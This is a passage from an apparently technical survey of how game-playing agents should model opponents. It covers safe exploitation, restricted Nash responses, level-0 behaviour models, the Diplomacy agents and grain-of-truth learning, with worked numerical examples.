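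Each narrower worst case protects the buyer only if its assumptions about the seller are right. A refusal that looks irrational in a single sale could make sense for a seller that wants a reputation for toughness in later ones. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) proposes a compromise in which an agent assumes that the others act rationally with some chosen probability and could do anything otherwise.

### Giving up some safety for gain

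Suppose an opponent's record in rock-paper-scissors suggests that it plays rock 50 percent of the time and paper and scissors 25 percent each. Always playing paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25 per round. But if that prediction is wrong and the opponent switches to scissors, paper loses every round.

| Strategy | Average gain per round if the model is right | Largest average loss per round |
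|---|---|---|
| Each action 1/3 of the time | 0 | 0 |
| Always paper | 0.25 | 1 |
| Rock 1/3, paper 2/3 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| Always paper with probability 2/3, otherwise uniform | 0.167 | 0.667 |

The last two strategies gain the same amount if the model is right, but the simple blend of paper and uniform play risks twice as much. The blend plays scissors, the worst choice against this opponent, one-ninth of the time, and it plays paper, which loses to scissors, seven-ninths of the time. The better mixture never plays scissors and includes rock to protect against scissors. Against an opponent that always plays scissors, it wins a third of the rounds and loses two-thirds.

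A player willing to lose at most ε per round on average can gain at most ε/2 per round against the model for ε up to 1/3, and at most (1 + ε)/8 beyond that. Accepting a third of the maximum risk therefore allows two-thirds of the maximum gain.

### Restricted Nash response

Johanson and colleagues have a method for finding mixtures like this in much larger games. They assume that the opponent follows the model with probability p and otherwise does whatever hurts the player most, knowing the player's strategy. The player's equilibrium strategy against this opponent is called a p-restricted Nash response. In effect, the player puts weight p on a population default and the rest on a worst-case default.

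*Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) describes how to compute it:

1. Make two copies of the game.
2. In the first copy, replace the opponent's decisions with random draws from the model.
3. Leave the opponent free in the second copy.
4. Start with a chance move that leads to the first copy with probability p and to the second otherwise, and show the result only to the opponent.
5. Find an equilibrium of the combined game with any standard method.

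In the rock-paper-scissors example, the answer is uniform play when p is below 2/3, one-third rock and two-thirds paper when p is between 2/3 and 8/9, and always paper when p is above 8/9. At p = 0.75, the free part of the opponent's play is about 42 percent paper and 58 percent scissors. Combined with the model, this makes rock and paper equally good for the player and scissors worse. In a game this small, a small change in p can make the strategy jump from one mixture to another.

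Johanson and colleagues proved that no strategy with the same limit on losses does better against the model. Let σ be the restricted response, v the value of the game and ε the exploitability of σ. The free part of the opponent's play holds σ to exactly v − ε, so σ earns

p × (payoff of σ against the model) + (1 − p)(v − ε).

Any other strategy with an exploitability of at most ε earns at least v − ε against that free part. If it also did better than σ against the model, it would earn more in total, which is impossible because σ is a best response to this opponent.

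In 2004, McCracken and Bowling proposed searching directly for the best strategy within a limit on losses. Johanson and colleagues report that this was too slow even for moderately sized games and had been used only in rock-paper-scissors.

### Results in poker

Johanson and colleagues tested their method in two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes and about 9 × 10¹⁷ game states. They grouped similar hands to reduce the game to about 6.5 billion states, and computed each restricted response in less than a day.

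They modeled each of seven poker programs by recording about 5 million hands it played against an opponent that called and raised at random, and counting how often the program took each action. They then computed a best response and a restricted response to each model, choosing p so that the restricted response could lose at most about 100 units per hand in the simplified game. A unit is a thousandth of a small bet, and a player who always folds loses 750 units per hand.

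The table gives average winnings per hand for four of the seven targets. The equilibrium program uses an approximate equilibrium strategy and has no model of its opponent. The last three columns are averages over the other six targets and the equilibrium program.

| Target | Best response against target | Restricted response against target | Equilibrium program against target | Best response against others | Restricted response against others | Equilibrium program against others |
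|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | 85 | 36 | −167 | 37 | 59 |
| A60 | 2,170 | 582 | 93 | −472 | 7 | 51 |
| A80 | 1,048 | 293 | 41 | −318 | 11 | 58 |
| S1239 | 106 | 111 | 70 | −11 | 52 | 54 |

The best responses did very badly against programs they were not designed for. A60 loses more than 2,000 per hand to its own best response, yet it beat all six of the best responses designed for other programs. The restricted responses won more against their targets than the equilibrium program did, and they still won on average against the other programs.

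Against those others, though, they won less than the equilibrium program did. If the other opponents are all equally likely, the restricted response to PsOpti4 is the better choice only when the chance of facing PsOpti4 is above about 31 percent. For A60, the threshold is only about 8 percent, because the gain from exploiting it is so large.

A player can also choose among several such strategies during a match. Johanson and colleagues built one program that chose among four restricted responses and another that chose among four best responses, each favouring whichever had worked best so far. Against two independently developed programs from a 2006 poker competition, the program with restricted responses won more than the equilibrium program did, and the one with best responses did poorly.

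With a single value of p, the player trusts the model equally everywhere, even in situations that the data doesn't cover. If the data contained no example of a situation, the 2007 model assumed that the program would call. In *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* (2009), Johanson and Bowling instead made the confidence at each decision depend on the number of observations there. The player then relies on the model where there is plenty of data and assumes the worst case where there is none.

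Another approach is to guard against every strategy that fits the data. *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* (Wang, Boularias and colleagues, 2011) builds a set of strategies that very probably includes the opponent's real one. In the rock-paper-scissors example, always playing paper earns, on average, the frequency of rock minus the frequency of scissors. If each estimated frequency could be off by 10 percentage points, that is at least 0.40 − 0.35 = 0.05 a round, so playing paper is safe. If the frequencies could be off by 20 points, always playing paper could lose 0.15 a round. This protection only works if the opponent keeps playing as it did when the player collected the data.

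Researchers have also trained neural networks to exploit opponents without computing an explicit trade-off. Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, trained a poker agent against a varied pool of weak players, using a network that takes earlier hands into account. The agent exploited weak opponents, including kinds it had not trained with, and did no worse than before against equilibrium opponents. This is weak evidence of safety, because an equilibrium opponent doesn't adapt to exploit anyone. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, always playing paper breaks even on average against an opponent that picks moves uniformly at random. Measuring how much the agent can lose would require an opponent that looks for its weaknesses.

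### Risking only what the opponent has given away

A restricted response can lose money from the first round. In *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (2015), Ganzfried and Sandholm asked whether a player in a repeated zero-sum game can exploit its opponent and still guarantee at least the value of the game on average. According to *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023), they had conjectured in earlier work that this was impossible. They later showed that it is possible if the opponent makes "gifts", mistakes that reduce its winnings even against a player who is playing safe.

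Ordinary rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, because a uniform player averages 0 against every action. Lucky wins don't count as gifts, and a player that risks them can lose on average. Suppose a player plays uniformly except that it switches to paper in round 2 if it won round 1. An opponent that knows this will play scissors after losing. The player averages 0 in round 1 and has a one-third chance of winning that round and then losing 1 in round 2, so its average total is −1/3.

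Now suppose the opponent has a fourth action, "pass", which loses to everything. If the opponent passes in round 1, the uniform player is certain to gain 1. The player can then play paper in round 2, and even if it loses, its total is 0, which is still the value of the game.

Ganzfried and Sandholm's algorithms keep a running tally of gifts. In one version, the tally k starts at 0, and the player repeats two steps:

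1. Play the best response to the model among strategies that can lose at most k on average in this round.
2. After seeing the opponent's action, add to k the expected payoff of the chosen strategy against that action, minus the value of the game.

The second step uses the expected payoff instead of the actual one so that lucky wins don't increase the tally.

*Best of Both Worlds* (2025) allows a small risk at the start, as long as the total possible loss stays below a fixed limit over any number of rounds. This makes exploitation possible even without gifts. For example, a rock-paper-scissors player could start with a tally of 1 and play one-third rock and two-thirds paper for as long as the tally covers a possible loss of 1/3. A perfect opponent would use up the tally in three rounds, and the player would then return to uniform play. Against the opponent that plays rock half the time, the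 tally rises by 2/3 after each rock and falls by 1/3 otherwise, so it grows by 1/6 a round on average. It still has about a 24 percent chance of running out at some point, or about 1 percent if the player starts with 3.

In experiments with a simplified poker game, the algorithm in *Best of Both Worlds* won at least as much as the maximin strategy. One opponent raised or called only when it held a king. The algorithm, which limits its losses, took longer to start exploiting this opponent than a standard learning method without such a limit, but then won at a similar rate.

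In full-size poker, even a cautious player usually has only an approximate equilibrium strategy, which an opponent could already exploit. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) therefore proposes a weaker standard, under which a player may adapt to an opponent if doing so makes the player no more exploitable than before.

### When the opponent fits none of the agent's models

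An agent can also start by trusting its models and become defensive only when the other agent's behaviour stops fitting them. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) adds this switch to interactive POMDPs, the framework for planning with nested models. The aleph (ℵ) refers to opponents outside the agent's models. An agent that reasons to a fixed depth can't model one that reasons more deeply, so the deeper agent can plant false beliefs in it, though the shallower agent may still notice that something is wrong.

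Their main test was a repeated ultimatum game with 12 rounds. In each round, a sender receives 1 unit of money and offers a share of it, in steps of a tenth, to a receiver. If the receiver rejects the offer, both get nothing. The receiver considers three kinds of sender, none of which models the receiver. One makes random offers. The other two are self-interested and start with offers near 0, then raise them after rejections, but one keeps at least 10 percent of the money and the other at least 50 percent. The receiver's best plan is to reject low offers from a self-interested sender to raise later offers, and to accept anything from a random sender, which it can't influence.

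A sender that models the receiver can exploit this plan by pretending to be random, because the receiver's models include a uniformly random sender. The deceptive sender opens with a fairly high offer, which a self-interested sender would be very unlikely to make, and then offers little. The receiver never corrects its mistake, because a random sender produces every sequence of 12 offers with the same probability, (1/11)¹², whether the offers are varied or almost all low. The deceptive senders kept 40 to 70 percent more than the receiver expected.

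Alon and colleagues gave the receiver two checks to run after every round, both based on 200 simulated games with each kind of sender:

- The first compresses the sequence of offers with the file-compression program gzip and compares the result with the simulated sequences. Repetitive offers compress too well to look random.
- The second compares the receiver's total earnings so far with the simulated totals.

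If a kind of sender fails either check, the receiver rules it out for the rest of the game. Once the receiver has ruled out every kind, it rejects every offer. A sender that reasons more deeply can foresee this, so it makes more varied and more generous offers to avoid setting off the checks.

The fallback of rejecting every offer is a threat rather than a maximin choice. Accepting an offer never leaves the receiver worse off in that round, so a maximin receiver has no reason to turn money down. A receiver that rejects everything becomes an opponent that would hurt itself to hurt the other side.

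In the games that Alon and colleagues illustrate, the checks cut the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's by more than 40 percent. But this ratio can fall even when both sides earn less, so the receiver's own earnings are more informative. The table compares them with a baseline of 0.1 per round for an exploited receiver and 0.5 for one facing a truly random sender.

| Sender | Baseline | Receiver's average per round with the checks |
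|---|---|---|
| Deceptive, keeps at least 10 percent | 0.1 | Above 0.1 at most settings, about 0.2 at best |
| Deceptive, keeps at least 50 percent | 0.1 | Below 0.1, except at the loosest settings |
| Truly random | 0.5 | About 0.4 at the loosest settings, much less at strict ones |

The checks therefore helped the receiver against one kind of deceiver. Against the other, they mostly reduced what both sides earned.

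The loss against a random sender comes from false alarms. By the end of the game, the receiver had wrongly ruled out a random sender in somewhat under half of the games at the loosest settings and in nearly all of them at the strictest. At one of the stricter settings, for example, the receiver's earnings must fall between the 30th and 70th percentiles of the simulated totals. A random sender fails that check about 60 percent of the time each round, and one failure rules the sender out for the rest of the game.

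The second test was a zero-sum game in which the fallback is a true maximin choice. Chance picks one of two payoff tables. Only the row player knows which, and neither player sees any payoffs until the end. One table gives the row player these payoffs, and the column player loses the same amounts:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| **Bottom** | 4 | 0 | −2 |

In the other table, top and bottom are swapped, and so are left and middle. A simple row player that expects random play chooses top, which averages 2, so the column player knows to choose middle. A deceptive row player first chooses bottom, so the column player believes the first table is in use and loses 4 by choosing left. A column player that reasons even more deeply sees through the trick and chooses right, and the row player then loses 2 each time it plays bottom.

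When Alon and colleagues gave the deceptive row player the first kind of check, it noticed that the column player's choices didn't fit its model and switched to top, where the worst it can get is 0. The column player responded with middle, and both earned 0. A maximin fallback works well here because the row player can guarantee itself 0 without any threat.

A deep enough opponent can also model the checks and stay just within their limits, although this restricts how much it can take. The checks can go wrong with well-meaning partners too. In the ultimatum game, the check on earnings fails when the receiver earns either more or less than expected, so an unusually generous sender can cause the receiver to reject everything. Alon and colleagues suggest that the receiver could react only to low earnings, but they note that a generous start may be part of a deception.

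## Assuming the others behave like a known population

If an agent has records of how others have behaved, it can use them to predict behavior instead of guarding against a worst-case opponent it may never meet. Suppose 225 of the last 250 pump sellers asked 70. The buyer can then estimate a 90 percent chance that a seller will ask 70, which is high enough for it to bid 70.

Counting works only if the records come from the same game. If the next seller can choose among five prices, counts of two prices don't predict how often sellers choose the other three. The buyer then needs a rule that predicts the seller's choice from the payoffs of an unfamiliar game.

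### Learning level-0 behaviour from 142 games

Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games*, looked for such a rule to replace the uniform default. They pooled data from ten experiments, in which people made 13,863 choices across 142 two-player games. In each game, both players moved once, at the same time.

They considered six features that might attract someone who isn't thinking about what the other player wants:

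| Feature | Action it favours |
|---|---|
| Best case | The one with the highest possible payoff |
| Worst case | The one with the highest guaranteed payoff |
| Regret | The one with the smallest possible regret |
| Fairness | One that could lead to the most equal payoffs |
| Symmetry | The one that pays most if both players choose it |
| Welfare | One that could lead to the highest total payoff |

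An agent with a worst-case default would follow the worst-case feature, one with a same-choice default would follow the symmetry feature, and one with a joint-outcome default would follow the welfare feature. When an agent assumes the others behave like a known population, the data determine how much each feature counts.

Let f(a) be 1 if feature f favours action a and 0 if it doesn't. The probability that a level-0 player chooses a is

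P(a) = [w₀ + Σ w_f f(a)] / Σ [w₀ + Σ w_f f(a′)],

where the outer sum in the denominator is over all available actions a′. The weights add up to 1, and w₀ is the weight on choosing uniformly. A feature that favours several actions splits its value among them, and one that favours all of them equally drops out.

For the pump seller, suppose the weights are 0.45 for uniform choice, 0.30 for fairness, 0.15 for the best case and 0.05 each for the worst case and symmetry. These are round numbers in the same order as the estimated weights. Symmetry doesn't apply, because the buyer and seller have different payoffs. Asking 80 has the better best case, 20 against 15. It also allows the most equal result, since both sides get nothing if there is no sale. Asking 70 has the better worst case, 10 against 0. With the 0.45 that each price gets from uniform choice, the totals are 0.90 for asking 80 and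 0.50 for asking 70, so a level-0 seller asks 80 with probability 0.90/1.40, or 64 percent.

To test a set of features, Wright and Leyton-Brown divided the games at random into ten groups. They fitted the weights to nine groups and measured how much probability the model assigned to people's actual choices in the tenth. They used each group in turn as the test, and repeated the procedure ten times with new divisions. This method, called cross-validation, shows whether a model predicts choices in games it was not fitted to.

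The best combination had four features: best case, worst case, fairness and symmetry. Adding regret or welfare improved the fit to the training games but worsened predictions for the test games. Fairness had by far the most weight, followed by the best case. An automated search, running 16 processes for 1,200 hours each, selected the same four features and added graded versions, which also take into account how high an action's payoff is. A simpler model with the four features and their graded versions, eight in all, predicted about as well as the search's model.

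The four-feature default beat the uniform default in all three models of reasoning tested: level-k, the cognitive hierarchy, and a version of the cognitive hierarchy with noisy choices. The eight-feature default did slightly better still. Level-k and the plain cognitive hierarchy had been the weaker models, and they improved the most, which left all three much closer together. Much of the gap between the models had therefore come from a poor default. But the four features were chosen partly for their test scores on these 142 games, so the improvement might be somewhat smaller on new ones.

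### How a wrong default can look like deeper reasoning

Suppose a researcher observes that 64 of 100 pump sellers ask 80. Under a uniform default, half of level-0 sellers ask 80, all level-1 sellers ask 70 and all level-2 sellers ask 80. The researcher could explain the data as a mix of 72 level-0 and 28 level-2 sellers. The four-feature default above explains the same data without assuming that any seller reasons about the buyer.

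Only data from many games can show which explanation is right, because the action that looks fair or has the best possible payoff is not always the one that a level-2 player would choose. The table shows how the estimates for the 142 games changed with the default.

| Default | Estimated share of level-0 players (median) | Weight on uniform choice |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.37 | All |
| Four features | 0.37 | Nearly half |
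| Eight features | 0.65 | Almost none |

The four-feature default left the share of level-0 players unchanged but moved about 20 percent of players from above level 3 to level 1. The eight-feature default moved players from all the higher levels to level 0. Wright and Leyton-Brown suggest that in models with a uniform default, high-level players had approximated the behavior of a more accurate level 0.

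Even with a uniform default, people may reason less than earlier work implied. Camerer and colleagues recommended an average of 1.5 steps of reasoning for the cognitive hierarchy, at which 22 percent of players take no steps. *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2013) put the average between 0.51 and 0.59. At 0.55, 58 percent of players take no steps.

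A very flexible default can cause the opposite error, because its level 0 may contain hidden strategic reasoning. GameNet, a neural network that predicts people's choices, learns an extremely complex level 0 from data. *ElementaryNet* (2025) introduces a network that provably cannot reason strategically. On its own, that network predicted much worse than GameNet. When both networks also included higher-level players who respond to level 0, they predicted equally well, even when ElementaryNet was restricted to features from earlier research, so GameNet's level 0 apparently included some strategic reasoning.

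Economists disagree about whether level-0 players exist. Crawford (2018), in *"Fatal Attraction" and Level-k Thinking in Games with Non-neutral Frames*, writes that most evidence suggests level 0 is only a starting point for other players' reasoning. Burchardi and Penczynski (2014), in *Out of your mind*, found otherwise by studying people's written reasoning in a guessing game. Players worked in teams of two, and each could send their teammate one message arguing for a number. About a third of participants didn't reason about the other players, and their choices were not uniform. Almost 60 percent of those who did reason about the others started from an average of exactly 50.

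If level-0 players are real and common, an agent should respond mainly to them. If they exist only in other players' beliefs, the agent should use level-0 behaviour to predict what those players will do.

### Whether a learned default carries over to other games

The features in Wright and Leyton-Brown's model depend only on payoffs, so the model ignores how a game looks. *How Portable Is Level-0 Behavior?* (Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden, 2014) studies games whose actions differ only in appearance. Two players saw the same row of four or eight boxes, one of which stood out, such as "love" among "hate", "detest" and "dislike". Each player chose a box. In the coordination game, both won if their choices matched, and in the discoordination game, both won if their choices differed. In hide and seek, the seeker won if the choices matched and the hider won if they didn't.

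If level-0 players don't think strategically, they should choose in the same way in all these games. In the coordination game, people chose the odd box 79 percent of the time with four boxes and 76 percent with eight. According to level-k, the odd box must therefore be the most common level-0 choice. The theory then predicts who will choose it in the other roles:

| Role | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
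|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discoordinator | Avoids it | Chooses it | Avoids it | Chooses it |
| Hider | Avoids it | Avoids it | Chooses it | Chooses it |
| Seeker | Chooses it | Avoids it | Avoids it | Chooses it |

Players at levels 1, 2 and 3 each choose the odd box in one of the three roles, and level-4 players choose it in all three. So whatever the mix of levels, people should choose it at least a third of the time on average across these roles. After allowing for mistakes, Hargreaves Heap and colleagues predicted at least 31 percent with four boxes and 28 percent with eight. People actually chose it 22 and 16 percent of the time, so the researchers rejected the combined hypothesis that level-k is correct and that both level-0 behaviour and the mix of levels stay the same.

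Crawford replied that even naive players can tell a coordination game from hide and seek, so there is no reason to expect the same level-0 behaviour in both. He also argued that people in coordination games often ask which rule would work best if everyone followed it, which is not level-k reasoning. But Hargreaves Heap and colleagues had already pointed out that if level 0 depends on the kind of game, it is no longer free of strategic thinking.

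Both positions imply that an agent shouldn't apply a default from one of these games to another without checking it. A default based only on payoffs doesn't solve the problem either, because every box has the same possible payoffs. Wright and Leyton-Brown's features therefore wouldn't distinguish between the boxes, and their model would predict that level-0 players choose uniformly.

Language models can respond to a game's wording as well as its payoffs. In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2026) gave GPT-4o instructions describing different depths of strategic reasoning. They chose the mix of instructions that best matched fewer than 200 human choices in the 11–20 game, then tested it on variants of that game. Some instructions with no basis in a theory of strategic reasoning, such as imitating historical figures, matched one variant but failed on others.

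An instruction that fits the data from one game may not work when the game changes. For example, in a game where one person decides how much of 20 dollars to give away, telling a model to offer a random amount between 6 and 9 dollars might match the data perfectly, but that instruction makes no sense if there are only 5 dollars to share. An instruction to be self-interested but fair works for both amounts.

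For a larger test, Manning and Horton generated 883,320 new games by varying the rules of the 11–20 game. They drew 1,500 at random and had 4,500 people play one each. On average, their agents gave the actions people chose 1.54 times as much probability as GPT-4o did without the instructions, 1.48 times as much as the cognitive hierarchy model did, and 1.38 times as much as a Nash equilibrium did. Because the sample was random, the results are good evidence for all 883,320 games. But every game was a variation on one design, so the results don't show how well the agents would predict a pump seller.

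### Anchoring to human play in Diplomacy

In large games, an agent needs a model of people that covers situations nobody has recorded. Between 2021 and 2022, researchers developed a way to build one for Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Players give orders to all their units at the same time and rarely succeed without others' support. In the "no-press" version, they can't send messages, so they must infer each other's intentions from their moves.

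Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA entirely through self-play. It was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy. In the seven-player game, one DORA agent did poorly among six agents built from human data, and one agent built from human data did extremely poorly among six DORA agents. Each kind of agent had learned to play well with its own population.

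The alternative is to start with a network trained to imitate human moves and let planning improve on it. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) does this by having each player maximise

expected payoff − λ × D(π, τ),

where π is the player's policy, τ is the imitation network's policy and D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π is from τ. The number λ controls how strongly τ anchors the player. If Q(a) is the expected payoff of action a against the others' current play, the best policy gives a a probability proportional to τ(a)e^(Q(a)/λ). With a uniform τ, this would be the noisy choice rule from noisy introspection.

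Suppose people choose one move 90 percent of the time and a second move 10 percent of the time, but the second is worth 0.1 more. When λ is 1, the anchored player chooses the better move 11 percent of the time. This rises to 23 percent when λ is 0.1 and to more than 99 percent when λ is 0.01. In Diplomacy, an anchored player with a λ of 0.1 predicted human moves as accurately as the imitation network did and scored much higher when playing against that network.

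*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu et al., 2022) used this idea to train two versions of an agent called Diplodocus. Each value of λ represented a type of player. When planning most of its moves, Diplodocus assumed that each player's λ was equally likely to be 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, then chose its own move using 0.0001. It could therefore expect others to play like people without having to play that way itself.

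The table compares it with DORA and with BRBot, which learned a best response to the imitation network. The scores are average shares of the points in a game, so an equal share would be about 14 percent. The last column covers 50 games per agent, each with six people.

| Agent | Other players in training | Score among AI agents | Score among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Anchored to human play, strongly or moderately | 28% | 27% |
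| Diplodocus-Low | Anchored to human play, strongly or very weakly | 29% | 26% |
| BRBot | Imitation network | 18% | 23% |
| DORA | Copies of itself | 13% | 13% |

Bakhtin and colleagues think BRBot did worse than Diplodocus because the imitation network makes more serious mistakes than people do, and a best response to it relies on those mistakes. The scores in games with people have margins of error of 3 or 4 points, so they don't clearly distinguish Diplodocus from BRBot or the best human players, though they do distinguish all three anchored or human-trained agents from DORA.

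Starting from human data was not enough to keep an agent compatible with people. When an agent that began as a network trained to imitate people went on to train by ordinary self-play, its moves became less and less like human ones. Training has to keep the agent's play close to human play throughout, not only at the start.

### When the population changes

A default that fits one population well can fail when the agent meets another. Suppose AI agents replace the human pump sellers, and the new sellers ask 80 half the time. A buyer that still expects 90 percent of sellers to ask 70 will keep bidding 70 and gain 20 on average, when it could gain 32.5 by bidding 80. DORA's results show that this problem can occur when an agent moves from a human population to an AI one, or the reverse.

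The agent can also change the population by acting on what it has learned. If buyers start to bid 80 regularly, sellers will find that asking 80 earns them 20 instead of 15, and the old records will stop being accurate. This is likely to happen faster if more buyers use the same program. Training against varied partners can make an agent less dependent on one population, and an agent can also correct its default as it plays.

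### Updating the default for one partner

Suppose an agent is playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma and always cooperates at first. From past data, it believes that 95 percent of players are reciprocators, who cooperate with a cooperator but defect by mistake 10 percent of the time. The other 5 percent always defect. If a new partner defects in the first round, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the partner is a reciprocator:

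(0.95 × 0.1) / (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 1) = 0.66.

The probability falls to 16 percent after a second defection in a row and to 2 percent after a third. The assumed rate of mistakes matters as much as the assumed mix of players. If the agent thought reciprocators made mistakes only 1 percent of the time, a single defection would lower the probability to 16 percent.

How quickly an agent should change its mind also depends on how much the members of the population differ. Suppose the pump buyer expects 90 percent of asks to be 70, but now deals with one seller repeatedly. If sellers differ a lot, the buyer might count its default as 10 earlier asks, 9 of them at 70. One ask of 80 then lowers its estimated chance of an ask of 70 to 9/11, or 82 percent, and it switches to bidding 80. If sellers are nearly identical, the buyer might count its default as 1,000 earlier asks, and it would switch only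 after 51 asks of 80 in a row.

Bayes' rule can't raise the probability of a hypothesis that starts at zero. In the prisoner's dilemma example, if the partner cooperates even once, the agent rules out a constant defector and becomes certain that the partner is a reciprocator. Suppose the partner is an opportunist who defects half the time, a type to which the agent assigned zero probability. The agent will treat every later defection as a mistake. It expects to earn 2.7 a round by cooperating but actually earns 1.5.

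If the agent had instead given opportunists an initial probability of 1 percent, taken from the reciprocators' share, it would consider its partner more likely than not to be an opportunist after ten rounds with five defections. After twenty rounds with ten defections, it would be more than 99 percent sure. The checks in ℵ-IPOMDP are another solution because they work without a model of the partner.

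### Kalai and Lehrer's condition

The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 what players' starting beliefs must include for the players to learn to predict each other in a repeated game. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, states their "grain of truth" condition as requiring that any event a player gives zero probability also has zero probability given how everyone really plays. An event can be an entire infinite sequence of moves.

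The simplest way to meet the condition is to give the other player's true strategy some positive probability w. Suppose that strategy involves no randomness. Each time the agent gives the other player's actual move a probability below one-half, the probability it gave to the whole history falls by more than half. But that probability can never fall below w, because the true strategy predicted every move. The agent can therefore make at most 6 such errors if w is 1 percent, and at most 19 if w is one in a million, however long the game lasts. Including unlikely strategies does little harm, and it reduces the risk of leaving out the true one, which can cause errors that never end.

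A uniform default on its own can fail the condition, even though it gives every finite sequence of moves a positive probability. An agent that is certain its partner tosses a coin every round gives zero probability to the partner cooperating forever. After a thousand rounds of cooperation, it still predicts a 50 percent chance of defection in the next round.

Kalai and Lehrer proved that if all players meet the condition, update by Bayes' rule and always choose a best response, their predictions become accurate and their play approaches a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. The players learn only about what actually happens, so if two agents always cooperate, each may never find out how the other would have responded to a defection.

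The condition is harder to meet than it looks, because each player's strategy depends on what that player believes about the other. The economist John Nachbar proved that players often can't keep a grain of truth in their beliefs and also respond optimally after every possible history. Thomas Norman later showed that this conflict can disappear if players only need to predict and respond well along the path that play actually takes, though it remains in some games, including rock-paper-scissors.

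Kang extends these results to language-model agents, which choose with some randomness and don't always give a best response. In Kang's model, an agent draws one possible strategy for the other player at random, according to its current beliefs, and responds optimally to that strategy. With payoffs scaled from 0 to 1, the most it can lose compared with a best response to all its beliefs is

1 − Σ p²,

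where p is the probability of each possible strategy. This is the chance that two independent draws would give different strategies. For an agent that is 66 percent sure its partner is a reciprocator and otherwise expects a constant defector, the limit is about 0.45. At 99 percent, it is about 0.02. Kang proves that if the true strategy is on each agent's finite list and the agents can eventually tell apart any strategies that call for different responses, play approaches an equilibrium of the repeated game.

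An agent that predicts only the other's next move has a weaker guarantee, that it approaches an equilibrium of a single round. In the prisoner's dilemma, that equilibrium is mutual defection, because cooperation depends on what the players expect in later rounds. Kang tested both kinds of agent by having Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, play against copies of itself in five repeated games. The results matched these predictions.

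The experiment gave each agent a short list of strategies designed to meet the condition, so it doesn't show what happens when a stranger uses a strategy not on the list. The theorem also doesn't guarantee a good outcome, since two agents that expect each other to defect forever are both correct and already in equilibrium.

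## What each assumption does in a negotiation

A negotiator has to predict what the other side will accept, so its default assumption affects how often it reaches a deal and how much it gains. The simplest case is a single round of the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a responder a whole number of units out of 10, and both get nothing if the responder refuses.

### The best offer under each default

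An offer of x earns the proposer, on average, (10 − x) times the chance that the responder accepts. The table shows how much the best offer depends on that chance.

| What the proposer assumes about the responder | Chance it accepts x | Best offer | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform: "accept" and "refuse" are equally likely | 1/2 | 0 | 5 |
| Uniform: its lowest acceptable offer could be anything from 0 to 10 | x/10 | 5 | 2.5 |
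| Worst case: it may do anything | 0 | No preference | 0 |
| Worst case: it may do anything that fits wanting more units | 1 if x is at least 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Cooperative: it goes along with any offer | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Cooperative: it agrees to any split that gives it at least half | 1 if x is at least 5 | 5 | 5 |

Both uniform defaults express ignorance about the responder, but one leads to the lowest possible offer and the other to an even split. If the proposer assumes the responder accepts half the time whatever the offer, raising the offer only lowers the proposer's expected payoff. If the proposer instead assumes that every minimum acceptable offer from 0 to 10 is equally likely, each extra unit offered raises the chance of a deal by 10 percentage points. The expected payoff from offering x of the 10 units is then x(10 − x)/10, which is highest at x = 5.

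An unrestricted worst-case default gives no guidance here, as in the pump sale with a seller that may refuse any price, because the proposer's security value is 0 whatever it offers. If the proposer assumes only that the responder prefers more units to fewer, an offer of 1 guarantees it 9. Adding this one assumption therefore turns a cautious rule into one of the greediest in the table. Minimax regret leads to a more moderate offer of 5. If the responder would have accepted 1, or would have accepted no less than 6, the proposer ends up with 4 units fewer than it could have had. Any other offer has a larger maximum regret.

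The cooperative default also needs more detail. A responder that does its part in the best joint outcome should accept any offer, because every accepted split totals 10. This gives the proposer a reason to offer nothing. The proposer offers an even split only if it also assumes that the responder cares about fairness, the feature with the most weight in Wright and Leyton-Brown's model of level-0 play.

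### What people accept

In laboratory experiments, people rarely refuse offers of 4 or 5 out of 10, but they refuse offers of 2 or less about half the time. An offer of 2 is a poor choice because it would have to be accepted more than 62.5 percent of the time to earn more, on average, than an even split that everyone accepts. For an offer of 4, the threshold is about 83 percent. A proposer with a population default learned from these experiments would offer 4 or 5.

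The uniform default over acceptable offers leads to almost the same offer, but it predicts that people will refuse an even split half the time, when they almost never do. A proposer using this default would turn down a game worth nearly 5 units if it could get a guaranteed 3 elsewhere.

People also favour an even split when the recipient cannot refuse. In the dictator game, one player decides how much to give the other. Participants in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models acting on their behalf?* (2026) rated giving 5 units as the most appropriate choice and giving nothing as the least.

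A default assumption based on people may not suit language models. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) found that GPT, Qwen and Llama models would accept less than people would, but DeepSeek would not. A proposer that had learned from human responders would probably offer the first three more than it had to. The models tested are now old, so newer ones could behave differently.

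### Simultaneous demands

Suppose both sides state their demands for a shared pool of q units at the same time. Each receives its demand if the two demands add up to no more than q. Otherwise, both get nothing. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, point out that the best response to a demand of s is q − s, and the best response to q − s is s. A level-2 agent therefore makes the same demand as a level-0 agent, so an observer can't tell them apart from their demands.

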